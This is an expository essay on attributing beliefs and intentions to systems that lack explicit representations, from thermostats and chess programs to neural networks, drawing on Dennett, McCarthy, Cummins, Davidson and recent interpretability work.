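# Attributing Assertions and Intentions to Systems with No Explicit Representations

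## The question and the cases that raise it

People describe many objects in words they otherwise use for one another. They say that a clock says it is three, a map says the river bends east, or a chess program wants to get its queen out early. Philosophers of mind and of language ask what such remarks mean and when, if ever, they are true. Computer scientists ask too, because they need a way to describe what a program knows and is trying to do. The hard cases are those in which the object contains no explicit representation of what is attributed to it, meaning no distinct physical item that carries that content and that the object stores and uses. The clock, for example, contains gears, but nothing in them reads "it is three".

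### Five cases

The first case is a wall clock. People report that it says three o'clock or, if it runs fast, that it "thinks" it is already ten past. In a common battery clock, a current keeps a quartz crystal vibrating at a known rate, a circuit counts the vibrations and sends out a pulse every second, and a small motor turns the gears that move the hands. No part of the clock checks the time of day. Somebody set the hands once, and they are right now only if they have kept pace since. Another clock that "says three" may have almost nothing in common with this one mechanically, and the difference hardly matters to the people who read them. The philosopher Dennett (1981) observes in *True Believers* that almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains brass wheels or silicon chips.

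A printed book differs from the other cases because the sentence we attribute to it is often actually in it. A guidebook says that the museum closes on Mondays, and those words are printed on page 40. But the book does nothing with them. It will not warn a reader against a Monday visit, and it can contain two contradictory sentences on facing pages with no effect on anything else in it. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, encountered this problem in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) when he considered how a trip-planning program should treat its sources. The program would have to ascribe knowledge to travel agents and airline reservation computers, but for books he could only suggest "a passive form of knowledge".

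People say that a road map "says" the river bends east, or that it "has" the bridge in the wrong place. The map consists of lines, colours and place names, and the names do not form sentences. The layout conveys the information. The marks are arranged roughly as the roads, towns and rivers are, so a driver can measure a distance that nobody wrote down.

People say that a thermostat "thinks the room is cold" or "is trying to keep it at twenty degrees". Manufacturers also talk this way. McCarthy (1983), in *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*, quotes the instructions for an electric blanket, which warn that a control left on a radiator will "think" the entire room is hot and turn the blanket down. Most thermostats of that period used a bimetal strip, made of two metals joined face to face. The metals expand at different rates, so the strip bends as the temperature changes and opens or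 closes a switch. The simple thermostat in McCarthy's 1979 paper turns the heat off one degree above the set temperature, turns it on one degree below, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. McCarthy is willing to ascribe to it exactly three beliefs (the room is too cold, the room is too hot, the room is OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He adds that it has no opinion about whether the heat is on or who won the battle of Waterloo.

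Chess programs attract the richest descriptions. In Dennett's example, the computer will not take your knight because it knows of a line of play that would then lose it a rook, and it does not want that. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, by the mathematician Claude Shannon, sets out the classic design. The program holds a coded record of the board and generates the legal moves, the replies to each, and so on to some depth. A formula, f(P), scores every position P at the end of a line, mostly by counting pieces, with checkmate treated as an enormous loss. The program then works backwards from the scores, assuming that the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the program, and plays the move with the best score under that assumption. This procedure is known as minimax. If the formula gives credit for pieces with many squares to move to, the program may well bring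 its queen out early in game after game, though it need not contain any instruction to do so.

These objects differ in what they store and in whether they do anything with it. The book stores sentences and the map stores structure without sentences, but both are inert. A thermostat acts but stores no sentences. The chess program acts on what it stores, which is largely numbers and tables. The clock is hard to classify because it moves constantly, but in a plain wall clock the position of the hands doesn't affect what the mechanism does next.

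None of them stores sentences and also acts on them. McCarthy had already proposed a program in 1959 that would keep sentences of a formal language in memory, draw inferences from them, and do whatever it concluded would advance its goals. One might expect to read such a program's beliefs directly from its memory. McCarthy admits that he would be somewhat embarrassed if his definition of belief fit an entirely different set of beliefs just as well.

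### The terms

A representation is a state or object that stands for something and can be accurate or inaccurate about it. *Cognitive Science* (Stillings, Weisler and colleagues, 1995), a textbook, illustrates this with a man named John. A painter's picture of him, a magnetic record of him in a computer and a friend's thought about him all represent John, though they have nothing physical in common. The textbook also counts his name as a representation. The name by itself stands for John without being accurate or inaccurate about him, but it is inaccurate when pinned to a stranger's jacket.

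The content of a representation, belief or statement is what it represents as being the case. A blue line on a map and the sentence "the river bends east below the bridge" can have the same content. People can also do different things with the same content. The logician Charles Peirce, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion*, remarked that someone can affirm, deny, doubt, wish or command a proposition without changing it.

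States such as believing, wanting or intending that something be so are propositional attitudes. If Ann believes that the shop is open and Ben hopes that it is, they have different attitudes with the same content. The wording of the "that" clause can affect whether the attribution is true. In *Intentionality*, Dennett and Haugeland (1987) give the standard example of Tom, who may believe that Cicero denounced Catiline without believing that Tully did, although Cicero and Tully were the same man.

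This sensitivity to wording makes it hard to say whether a thermostat believes that the room is too cold or that its strip is too straight. Dennett notes that the thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler, and that the same control mechanism, wired to other devices, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. McCarthy responds that one can ascribe the belief without crediting the thermostat with an understanding of "too cold". He writes that the internal structure of "The room is too cold" is "a part of our language ...".

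An assertion is the act of putting forward a content as true, and the asserter can be held to account for it. Someone who says "There is beer in the fridge" has normally made an assertion, and a guest who finds the fridge empty can complain. Someone who asks "Is there a beer in the fridge?" asserts nothing. Uttering a declarative sentence is not enough either. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, "If it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street", the speaker utters the words "it is raining" without saying whether it is. Theorists disagree about how far norms and accountability are essential to assertion, and some accounts do without them. This disagreement matters a good deal to whether a clock can assert anything, because nobody can hold a clock to account.

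An intention commits an agent to a course of action, while merely wanting an outcome does not. A gardener can intend to water the beds this evening, but she can only want rain. McCarthy sets a weaker condition for machines in *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*, where a machine intends to do something if people can regard it as believing that it will attempt to do it. This condition leaves out commitment, or at most implies it through the word "attempt".

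"Intention" is easily confused with "intentionality", which means being about something. Medieval philosophers coined "intentionality" from the Latin *intendo*, to point or aim at something, and Franz Brentano revived it in the nineteenth century as the mark that sets minds apart from physical things. As Dennett and Haugeland explain, a belief about icebergs has intentionality, but an iceberg does not. The believer need not be planning to do anything about icebergs, since intentions are only one kind of state with intentionality. Dennett uses this broad sense in "intentional stance", his name for predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

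A further distinction is between derived and original meaning. An object has derived meaning when its meaning comes from the attitudes of those who make, copy or use it. On the account Dennett and Haugeland set out, the ink marks "Napoleon was exiled to Elba" are about Napoleon because they form a sentence in a language used by people who have beliefs about him and want to communicate about him. Original meaning does not come from anyone else's attitudes, and the usual example of a state that has it is a person's own belief that Napoleon was exiled to Elba.

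On the familiar view, books, maps and chess computers have only derived meaning, even though some of a chess computer's internal states represent the current position on the board. Dennett and Haugeland report this view without endorsing it, and call it a persuasive theme rather than an argument. They think the most promising approach denies original meaning even to the representations in human minds.

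### Three questions that are easily run together

Suppose someone says that a thermostat believes the room is too cold. We can ask whether saying this is useful, whether it is literally true, and what inside the thermostat would make it true. People regularly switch between these questions, often within a single argument.

McCarthy gives a good example from his own house of how attributing beliefs to a machine can be useful. The upstairs was too hot, and he asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold up there or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was too cold. Neither was mistaken; a valve had stuck, and the hot water would not shut off. Talking about mistaken beliefs was a convenient way to list the possible faults, and it would have been just as convenient for a householder who thought it absurd that a thermostat could believe anything.

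An attribution can be useful without being true. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a second-best path. The electrician added that you can protect a water pump by making a better path more obvious to the lightning. The advice was sound, but few people would conclude that lightning has wants. McCarthy therefore distinguishes useful ascriptions from legitimate ones. An ascription is useful, he says, when it helps someone understand, predict, repair or improve the machine, and legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine that it expresses about a person. He thinks it is legitimate to ascribe beliefs to simple thermostats, even though we don't need to do so to understand them. Legitimacy in this sense is closer to literal truth than usefulness is, but a critic could accept that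 the information is the same and still deny that the thermostat believes anything.

A further question is what would make the attribution true. A stored sentence cannot be enough on its own. Stillings and colleagues imagine a tape recorder that endlessly plays "The queen of England is the richest woman in the world", and the recorder does not believe the sentence. It is much less clear whether a stored sentence is necessary. McCarthy points out that someone who says that the dog wants to go out is not claiming that the dog can form the thought "I want to go out", and does not know enough about dogs' nervous systems to be describing the dog's.

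McCarthy's notation for machines is also independent of the mechanism. He writes B(s, p) for the claim that a machine in state s believes the sentence p. For a thermostat, s might be a position of the strip and p the sentence "The room is too cold". The observer picks the language of these sentences for convenience, and McCarthy expressly does not assume that the machine represents them in any way. So B(s, p) can be the right description of a device in which p appears nowhere. The notation doesn't specify what about state s makes the description right.

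Dennett describes two ways of thinking about belief. One treats having a belief as like having a virus, an internal fact that outsiders can only make educated guesses about. The other treats it as like having style or talent, where the answer depends on interpretation. Dennett thinks a theorist need not choose only one, and he takes something from each, but the two positions that have shaped most of the debate roughly match these two views.

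According to interpretationism, a system has the attitudes whose attribution best explains its behaviour. On this view, if the best explanation of a chess program's play includes a desire to get its queen out early, the program has that desire regardless of what its memory contains.

According to representationalism, having an attitude requires an inner representation that has the attitude's content and plays the right causal role. On this view, a chess program with no such representation does not want to get its queen out early, even if it regularly does so.

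## Representing something without storing it

Dennett's *Styles of Mental Representation* (1983) distinguishes three ways a content can be in a system. Knowing them makes the dispute between interpretationists and representationalists easier to follow. The essay argues against the assumption, which Dennett thought common in cognitive science, that a system which models something must contain a string of symbols or some other structure that codes for it.

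A system represents a content explicitly if it stores and uses an item with that content, such as a figure in a spreadsheet cell. It represents a content implicitly if the content follows logically from what it represents explicitly. Spitzer (2016), in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a system that stores "Eeyore is a donkey" and "All donkeys have ears". This system implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears, even if the question has never come up. A system represents a content tacitly if the way it is built makes it behave in accordance with that content, although it stores no item with that content.

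Everyday English uses "implicit" for both implicit and tacit representation, which causes much confusion. One can find out what a system represents implicitly by working out what its stored items entail. They don't entail a tacit representation, so to find one, one has to examine the mechanism or watch what it does.

A system may also be unable to derive something it represents only implicitly. Prolog programs, which consist of facts and logical rules, ordinarily follow one line of inference to its end before trying another. If that line never ends, the program never reaches a conclusion that its stored facts imply.

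### The pocket calculator

Dennett asks whether a pocket calculator represents the truths of arithmetic explicitly, implicitly or tacitly. When someone keys in 2 + 3, the calculator stores each digit as a pattern of high and low voltages. These patterns are explicit representations, as are the interim results and the 5 on the display.

A calculator does not, however, store the rules of addition as sentences. In binary notation, 2 is 10 and 3 is 11. To add them, a simple circuit starts with the right-hand column, where 0 and 1 give 1 with nothing to carry. In the left-hand column, 1 and 1 give 0 and a carry, so the answer is 101, which is five. The carry comes from a few transistors whose output is high only when both inputs are high. The circuit produces it without looking up a sentence such as "one and one make nought, carry one".

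A calculator can add because engineers who knew the rules of arithmetic arranged its circuits so that the outputs would conform to them. The rule for addition is not explicit in the calculator. It is not implicit either, because the digits 2 and 3 do not imply any rule for adding them, and the calculator stores nothing else that does. Dennett says the calculator has a competence to produce explicit answers to explicit questions, and Spitzer concludes that its circuitry tacitly represents how to do arithmetic.

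Another calculator might contain a table with an entry for every pair of digits. It would represent "2 + 3 = 5" explicitly, because it would retrieve that entry and use it. A user doing ordinary sums couldn't tell the two calculators apart unless they were damaged. Spoiling one table entry would affect only the sums that use it, whereas breaking a carry circuit would affect every sum that needs a carry in that column.

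Spitzer defends counting tacit representations as representations by appealing to the philosopher Fred Dretske's account, on which a state represents something if it carries information about it and has the function of doing so. She argues that a swimmer who can do a flip-turn has information about how to do one, and that a calculator's circuits carry information about how to add, as their designers intended. She applies the same account to crickets. A female cricket finds a male by his song, and her hearing is tuned to the frequency of her own species' song, so she needs no map of her surroundings and no separate step of recognising the song. The philosopher Andy Clark concluded that the cricket manages without anything worth calling an internal representation. Spitzer replies that this is true only of explicit representations, and that the cricket's body tacitly represents how to find a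 mate.

The weak point in her argument is its appeal to function. A carry circuit's function is to produce carries, and it isn't obvious that it also has the function of carrying information about them. A critic of Dennett objected in 1988 that an arithmetic circuit no more contains representations of the laws of arithmetic than a paper aeroplane in flight contains representations of the laws of aerodynamics. The critic suggested that something may "represent" without containing representations, as when a senator represents a voter in Washington. If Dennett means only this, the tacit category is harmless but adds nothing to the list of things inside the machine.

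### The queen that comes out early

Dennett's most famous example comes from "A Cure for the Common Code?", his review of Jerry Fodor's *The Language of Thought*, which argued that thinking consists of operations on sentence-like representations in the brain. Dennett heard the designer of a chess program criticise a rival program by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful to an opponent because, as the designer went on to say, you can usually count on chasing that queen around the board.

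According to Dennett, the rival program contained many levels of explicit representation, but nothing in it was even roughly synonymous with "I should get my queen out early". The designer had described a feature that, in Dennett's words, emerges "in an entirely innocent way" from the program's computations.

Dennett does not describe the program's contents in more detail, but it presumably had a board record and a scoring formula, as in Shannon's design. Neither specifies when to move the queen. He also does not explain what made the program bring its queen out, and *Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) shows that several quite different mechanisms would fit Dennett's account.

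Cummins first distinguishes the text of a program from what the machine constructs when it runs. The text might never mention the queen but include a rule that, in certain circumstances, sets up the goal of deploying the highest-rated piece. If those circumstances usually arise in the opening, the running machine will store the goal DEPLOY THE QUEEN, which is an ordinary explicit representation. Cummins sets this case aside as boring, since Dennett surely meant one without any such goal, but it shows that reading a program's code may not reveal its goals.

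In another version, the program brings its queen out early because of the order in which it considers moves. Suppose it tries its lower-rated pieces first and turns to the queen only when none of them has an acceptable move. Suppose also that the programmer designed the scoring for the middle and end of the game, and so gave heavy credit for aggression. Few opening moves are aggressive, so few score well, and the program reaches the queen much too soon, even though trying it last looks like a way of keeping it at home. The program is then in effect assuming that the other moves aren't good enough, though it has recorded no such judgement.

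Programmers often rely on information that a system has without storing it. Cummins imagines a program for diagnosing faulty circuits that checks the capacitors only after it has verified that the power supply is working. While it checks the capacitors, the system contains the information that the power supply is working, even if no entry in memory records it. Dennett similarly describes a lift that switches between a workday program and one for nights and weekends. While the workday program is running, the lift tacitly represents that it is a working day.

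The explanation might also lie partly outside the machine. Cummins gives the example of directions to his house that read "Two lefts, a right, opposite the blue Chevy station wagon". They lead to a particular house, but nobody could work out where it is without following them on the ground or on a detailed map. Similarly, a chess program might have poor tactics for controlling the centre, which good opponents exploit until only the queen can protect its knights. Its queen would come out early in game after game because good opponents respond in similar ways. Cummins thinks it misleading to say that this program thinks it should deploy its queen, and says that if anybody has that goal, it is the opponent.

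Cummins denies that a chess program believes it should get its queen out early, even if it contains the instruction IF IT IS EARLY IN THE GAME THEN DEPLOY THE QUEEN. The programmer had that belief, but the machine is only disposed to act on it. It executes the rule without representing it, much as a rubber band stretches when somebody pulls it. For a state to count as knowledge or belief, Cummins requires at least that it be a representation in the running system, available as a premise in reasoning, and open to assessment against evidence. The machine's record of the board position can come close to meeting these conditions, but the instruction doesn't, because the machine cannot reason from it or learn that it is bad advice.

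An interpretationist need not accept those conditions, which belong to the other side of the dispute. But the differences between mechanisms matter to an interpretationist too, because different mechanisms support different predictions. Against a weak opponent who never threatens the knights, the program with poor centre tactics might leave its queen on its starting square, while the program with the explicit instruction would still bring it out. The designer's remark fits both programs only against typical opponents. Fodor replied to the example that representationalism requires stored items for what a system thinks about, but not for the rules by which it thinks.

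### Why some competence has to be tacit

An engineer can't eliminate tacit representation by writing every rule down, as an old argument shows. In a dialogue that Lewis Carroll published in 1895, Achilles tries to make a tortoise accept a conclusion that follows from two premises. The tortoise grants the premises but asks why he should accept the conclusion. Achilles gets him to add a third premise, that if the first two are true then the conclusion is true. The tortoise grants this too, then asks why he should accept the conclusion given all three. Each premise Achilles adds raises the same question, so he never gets the tortoise to accept the conclusion.

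Gilbert Ryle, the Oxford philosopher whom Dennett credits with the point, made the same kind of argument about intelligent action in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). The argument can also be applied to machines.

1. Suppose that a system can apply a rule only by first consulting a stored statement of it.
2. Consulting a statement and doing what it says is something a system can do correctly or incorrectly, so there is a further rule for doing it.
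3. By the supposition, the system can apply this further rule only by first consulting a stored statement of it.
4. Using that statement calls for yet another rule, and so on without end.
5. No finite system can complete an endless series of consultations before it acts, so no system could ever apply a rule.
6. Some systems do apply rules. The supposition is therefore false.

Anyone who objects to the second step by saying that a machine just uses its stored statements, with no further rule involved, has conceded the conclusion, because using statements without a further rule is the kind of competence in question. Adding a master rule, "do whatever the stored rules say", that also covers its own use doesn't help, because the system would have to consult the master rule before it could consult it.

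The regress argument shows that at some point a system must act on a rule without looking it up, but it sets no limit on how many other rules the system can store. An ordinary computer may hold millions of explicit instructions in memory, and its processor carries them out because of the way its circuits work. Whether a given chess program stores "get the queen out early" as a sentence and reasons from it therefore depends on the program, and the regress argument can't settle it.

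The argument shows only that consulting representations has to stop somewhere. It doesn't show that the competence at the bottom represents anything, so a critic who thinks calculators are like paper aeroplanes can accept it.

### Procedures, and the cost of retrieval

The critic who compared arithmetic circuits to paper aeroplanes also complained that Dennett's scheme leaves out procedures. Many programs have a database of facts and a separate set of rules for operating on it. The programmer can read, edit or delete each rule. But the rules are not in the database and do not follow from its entries, so under Dennett's scheme the program represents them neither explicitly nor implicitly. Yet it seems wrong to class them with the calculator's wiring, where no separable part may correspond to a given law of arithmetic. Dennett himself often wrote as if such rules were explicit.

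Cummins suggests sorting this out by asking which system a rule is explicit for. If the chess program runs on a general-purpose computer, its instructions may well be stored on a disk and read by another program, called an interpreter. The instructions are data for the interpreter but not for the chess program, which simply runs. If an engineer built the same program directly into hardware, it would play the same chess with no stored instructions to read.

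The difference affects performance as well as terminology. Cummins describes a program for repairing appliances that might store the belief "If the appliance isn't plugged in, then it won't start" and infer that it should check the plug. It might instead store the rule "If the appliance doesn't start, find out if it is plugged in". Or the rule might be an instruction that the program merely executes. The first program has to infer what to do, so Cummins expects it to be slower and to make different mistakes. On his view, a program that only executes the instruction knows neither the belief nor the rule, although it checks the plug every time.

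Dennett's definitions also treat explicitness as all or nothing. In *When is Information Explicitly Represented?* (1990), the cognitive scientist David Kirsh proposed measuring it by how much computation a system must perform to extract the information. Most of us recognise the number five at once from the numeral "5". "The fifth root of 3125" represents the same number less explicitly, because we have to calculate it, and "the seventeenth root of 762,939,453,125" takes even more calculation. The measure is relative to the user, so all three might be equally easy for somebody who had memorised the powers of five. Kirsh counted information as fully explicit when the system can extract it in constant time, meaning that the work doesn't grow with the size of the problem.

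This proposal recognises something that the stored-or-not test misses, which is that a fact stored in a badly organised archive may be less useful than one the system can derive in a moment. But it also makes an item's physical presence count for less than one might expect, and a later critic denied Kirsh's claim that the ordinary notion of explicitness is confused. *Explicitness with psychological ground* (*Minds and Machines*, 1998) offers a compromise that keeps a structural requirement but treats explicitness as a matter of degree.

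Kirsh's measure compares representations by how much work it takes to extract information from them. It is most useful for the boundary between explicit and implicit, which it makes a matter of degree. It helps little with Dennett's chess program. An observer could extract "I should get my queen out early" by watching a few dozen games, but the program has no representation from which it could extract this with any amount of work.

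### Features and tacit knowledge in neural networks

The same distinction now matters in practice to researchers who study the insides of neural networks. At each stage of processing, a network's activity is a long list of numbers, or a point in a space of many dimensions. Researchers have found that particular directions in this space often go with recognisable features of the input, such as Arabic text. They look for these directions with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the activity from a few entries at a time in a very large dictionary of directions. One dictionary made at the AI company Anthropic had 34 million entries, and its makers speculated that there might be orders of magnitude more features to find.

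In *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, questioned the reasoning behind such estimates. He accepted that networks represent many things as directions, but doubted that they represent everything, or nearly everything, this way, and that each direction has a single meaning a person could understand in isolation. Researchers had noticed that models can state facts for which nobody has found a feature, and had inferred that the features exist but haven't been found. That inference works only if a network has no other way to represent a fact. In Dennett's terms, a direction that stands for a feature is an explicit representation, and the network might know some things tacitly. One proposal for making AI safe is to list all of a model's features and check each for danger, but such a list would leave out whatever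 the model represents tacitly.

In his version of the regress, we explain how a player chooses a move by saying she has a picture of the board in her mind, but she still has to choose a move on the pictured board, which is more or less the problem we began with. Similarly, finding a direction that is active on Arabic text doesn't explain how the network recognises Arabic. It might be responding only to the letters, or to grammar as well, which would be much harder to explain.

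Smith's main example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess by playing against itself. It combines a neural network that evaluates positions with a search through possible continuations. Suppose AlphaZero prefers move A to move B because a very deep search found that the positions following A were better on average. Smith says that its disposition to choose A is then tacit, and that the reasons for the choice may not be explicit anywhere in the system. He accepts that some variable must record the choice itself.

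AlphaZero is a good example of a system that makes excellent decisions without storing general reasons of the kind a chess teacher would give, for instance that a move frees the bishop. Its search does store a running average value for every move it has tried, so the fact that move A has scored better than move B can be read from memory. The example leaves open how much language models work like this, and Smith says he would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model's weights. He also thinks an organism can pursue goals without storing them.

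He later thought the essay had been too cautious, and that a better title would have said the hypothesis *is* wrong. He had come to believe that the regress had probably ruled out, all along, any version in which each feature has one clear meaning. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, something still has to explain how the feature understands the concept. He still thought sparse autoencoders were useful approximations for exploring a model.

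In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) applies to language models a different notion of tacit knowledge, which the philosopher Martin Davies set out in 1990. Davies wanted a notion that required more than behaving as if one followed a rule, but less than storing the rule. Conforming to a rule is too weak a standard. A network that sorts photographs of cats and dogs may conform equally well to a rule about pointed ears and a rule about slit pupils, and its successes do not show which of them, if either, describes how it works.

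Davies's main condition is that when several transitions from input to output share a pattern, a single internal mechanism must cause them all. The calculator with adding circuits meets this condition for carrying, but the one with a table does not. Budding's example is a network that completes sentences about tourist attractions. To have tacit knowledge that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, the network must use the same mechanism to complete both "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to". Davies adds that the inputs and outputs must have meanings, and that inputs alike in meaning must share some physical property that activates the common mechanism.

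He thought neural networks with distributed representations fail this last requirement. The pattern of activity for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs from the pattern for "coffee" in "a cup of coffee", so the two inputs share no property that could trigger the same mechanism. Budding thinks his requirement is too strict. Language models turn words into lists of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. She argues that this similarity is enough if it leads the network to process the inputs in the same way.

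As evidence that it does, she cites a 2022 experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues. They disrupted a language model's activity until it no longer gave the right answer, then restored the activity piece by piece to see which parts brought the answer back. This pointed to certain middle layers of the network. They then altered the weights there so that the model would place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The change carried over to paraphrases of the original prompt and mostly left unrelated facts alone. If the model had memorised each sentence separately, changing one should not have changed the others.

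Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Some edits failed to spread to paraphrases, and some affected unrelated facts. The model she discusses, GPT-J, is an early one. More seriously, Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that editing other layers worked about as well as editing the layers that tracing had identified, so tracing may not locate the mechanism responsible.

It is also unclear whether success here would make the knowledge tacit in Dennett's sense. If one identifiable component held the Eiffel Tower's location and the network used it to answer questions, that component would look much like an explicit representation in an unfamiliar format. Budding partly grants this, saying that a rule researchers could in principle find and interpret would be tacit only in that finding it takes a lot of work, and would be explicit in a more fundamental sense. Her evidence therefore gives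 little support to Smith's suspicion that some of what models know has no feature of its own. If the fact is instead spread across the network with no one part responsible, Dennett's label will fit better, but it will be harder to show that the model meets Davies's condition of a common mechanism.

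## Interpretationism and the test of good explanation

An interpretationist can leave open how a chess program or a neural network stores what it knows, as long as the attributions explain what it does. Dennett argues for one of the boldest versions of this view, on which to believe something is just to be a system to which the most predictive interpretation attributes that belief.

To predict a system's behavior from the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will do whatever would serve those desires if the beliefs were true. By default, we assume it believes all the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has made available. A false belief needs a special explanation, which will consist mostly of true beliefs. For example, a man who wrongly thinks there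 is a snake on the barstool still correctly believes that he is in a bar and that the stool is nearby.

Dennett contrasts this with two other methods. From the physical stance, we predict what an object will do from its composition and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we ignore its composition and assume it will work as its designer intended, which is how most people predict when an alarm clock will ring.

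### McCarthy's criteria and Davidson's charity

McCarthy called an ascription legitimate if it expresses the same information about a machine as it does about a person, but this doesn't settle which beliefs to ascribe. He doubted that a single definition of belief could cover every machine in every environment, and instead listed criteria for judging a set of ascriptions as a whole. The beliefs should be as consistent as possible and include the obvious consequences of at least some of them. New beliefs should follow from old ones or come from observation or messages. The machine should mostly do what it believes will achieve its goals. If two sets account equally well for its behaviour and internal changes, the smaller set is better.

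The thermostat with three beliefs passes the test because its beliefs are consistent, come from observation, and lead to action that suits its goal. McCarthy concedes that we gain little by describing one familiar thermostat this way. We gain more when we consider thermostats in general, because the same three beliefs fit them all even though they measure temperature by different mechanisms. A car is more complex than a thermostat, yet McCarthy notes that it is hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to a car, so complexity is not the criterion. A stone that neither changes nor behaves gets no beliefs, because the smallest adequate set of beliefs is empty.

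A plain wall clock is closer to the stone than to the thermostat. Its hands move, but nothing else it does depends on where they are, so attributing a belief about the time to it adds nothing to the explanation. An alarm clock's ringing does depend on the time it keeps, but we can already predict when it will ring from the design stance.

More than one set of beliefs may pass the test. McCarthy mentions that we could instead give the thermostat one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be, and he can't say which version is better. In such cases, he says, a machine believes a sentence only if every reasonably good set includes it. He expects serious rivals to be rare, just as a cipher almost never has two different solutions that fit unless the message is very short. But a thermostat does so little that, like a very short message, it may fit more than one interpretation.

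Donald Davidson, another leading interpretationist, began with language. His central case was radical interpretation, in which an interpreter works out from scratch what the speaker of an unknown language means. This is difficult because the interpreter must "deliver simultaneously a theory of belief and a theory of meaning" (Davidson, quoted in Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025, *AI Wellbeing*). If Kurt says "Es regnet" whenever it is raining nearby, the words probably mean that it is raining, but they could mean that the sun is shining if Kurt is always wrong about the weather.

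Davidson's solution was the principle of charity. The interpreter assumes that the speaker is mostly right and mostly consistent, by the interpreter's own standards, and can then work out the meanings. Davidson thought some such assumption was necessary because without it nothing Kurt did would favour one translation over another. He also held that a fully informed interpreter could learn all there is to learn about a speaker's beliefs. But he was much stricter than Dennett about what can have beliefs. In *Thought and Talk* (1975) he argued that a creature can have thoughts only if it can interpret someone else's speech, which rules out thermostats and chess programs.

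Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, object to building charity into the definition of belief. If beliefs were mostly true by definition, a creature whose states were mostly false would have no beliefs, but it might have what they call "shmeliefs", which work exactly as beliefs do but don't have to be mostly true. Defining "belief" more strictly can't show that shmeliefs are impossible. Charity could still be a good method for finding out what a creature believes, although it makes widespread mistakes hard to attribute.

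Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini sort these versions using a distinction from the philosopher William Child. According to pure interpretationism, being interpretable as having a belief is enough for having it, while supplemented interpretationism adds a further condition. One might want such a condition because some pure versions imply that a thermometer has beliefs. One candidate is Davidson's requirement that a believer have language. Another is Dennett's requirement that treating the system as a believer explain it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact.

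### The lectern

Dennett raises the main objection to pure interpretationism himself, using the lectern in the room where he was speaking.

1. Suppose that a system has any beliefs and desires whose attribution correctly predicts its behaviour.
2. Attribute to the lectern the belief that it stands at the centre of the civilised world, and a desire to stay there above all else.
3. A rational agent with this belief and this desire would stay put.
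4. The lectern does stay put, so the attribution predicts its behaviour correctly.
5. By the supposition, the lectern has this belief and this desire.
6. Anyone can invent beliefs and desires like these for any object. Everything is therefore a believer, and calling something a believer tells us nothing about it.

Dennett rejects the supposition because an attribution has to let us predict something we couldn't already predict. We already knew that the lectern would do nothing, and we chose its beliefs to fit. The intentional stance is often the only practical way to predict what people, animals and many computers will do.

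This reply seems to make belief depend on the observer. An engineer can predict a thermostat's behavior without attributing beliefs to it. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians so good at physics that they could likewise predict our behavior from our particles alone. If belief depends on whether an observer needs the intentional stance, we would be believers to one another but not to the Martians. Dennett agrees that this would be intolerable.

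Dennett answers that the Martians would be missing a real pattern. They could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he ordered 500 shares of General Motors, and still not see that countless other movements, by him or someone else, would have had the same effect on the market. In another example, an Earthling overhears Mrs Gardner on the telephone, asking her husband to pick up some wine because he is bringing his boss home to dinner. The Earthling predicts that a car carrying two people and a bottle will arrive within the hour. A Martian can predict this too, but only by calculating every turn and near-collision on the way. Observers can choose whether to use the intentional stance, but how well it works is an objective fact.

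McCarthy's paper suggests another reply to Nozick, based on robots living inside the game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. These robots could know the complete physics of their world and its exact starting state. But a simulation run inside that world would be slower than the world itself, so they could never use it to predict what another robot was about to do. McCarthy claims, though he admits he has no proof, that a successful robot would have to ascribe beliefs and purposes to the others. Nozick's Martians avoid this problem only because they calculate from outside the system they are predicting.

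Neither reply settles whether a thermostat is a believer. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, thinks Dennett should have ruled thermostats out, and offers a stricter test, the "unity condition". It allows us to attribute beliefs and desires only when they group together episodes that no simpler description covers. Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles and draws them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. A rule linking one kind of stimulus to one kind of movement covers everything it does, so there is no reason to say that it wants food. But if it seeks food by many different movements, in surroundings that share only the availability of food, we need the idea of getting food to describe what it does.

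A thermostat fails this test because its switch moves whenever its strip bends far enough. McCarthy also appeals to unity, but he finds it across the whole class of thermostats, whereas Bennett requires it within the behaviour of a single one. Bennett's version fits our ordinary practice better, since we don't usually decide what an animal wants by asking how other animals are built.

### A robot and its charger

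An attribution can predict more than a simpler description does. Suppose, for example, a robot passes through ten junctions, each with four exits, and always takes the exit on the shortest route to its charger. An observer with a map of the building wants to record the robot's behaviour as briefly as possible.

She could list the ten turns in a table. Picking one of four exits takes two bits, or two yes-or-no answers, so the table takes 20 bits. Alternatively, she could record a goal and work out the turns from the map. If the charger could be in any of 64 places, naming the right one takes 6 bits. To allow for mistakes, she might assume the robot takes a wrong turn 10% of the time. Each correct turn then has a probability of 0.9 instead of 1, which adds log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15 bits, per junction and about 1.5 bits over all ten. The total is about 7.5 bits, compared with 20 for the table.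 If she began by thinking the two kinds of description equally likely, she should now favour the goal by about 5,700 to 1.

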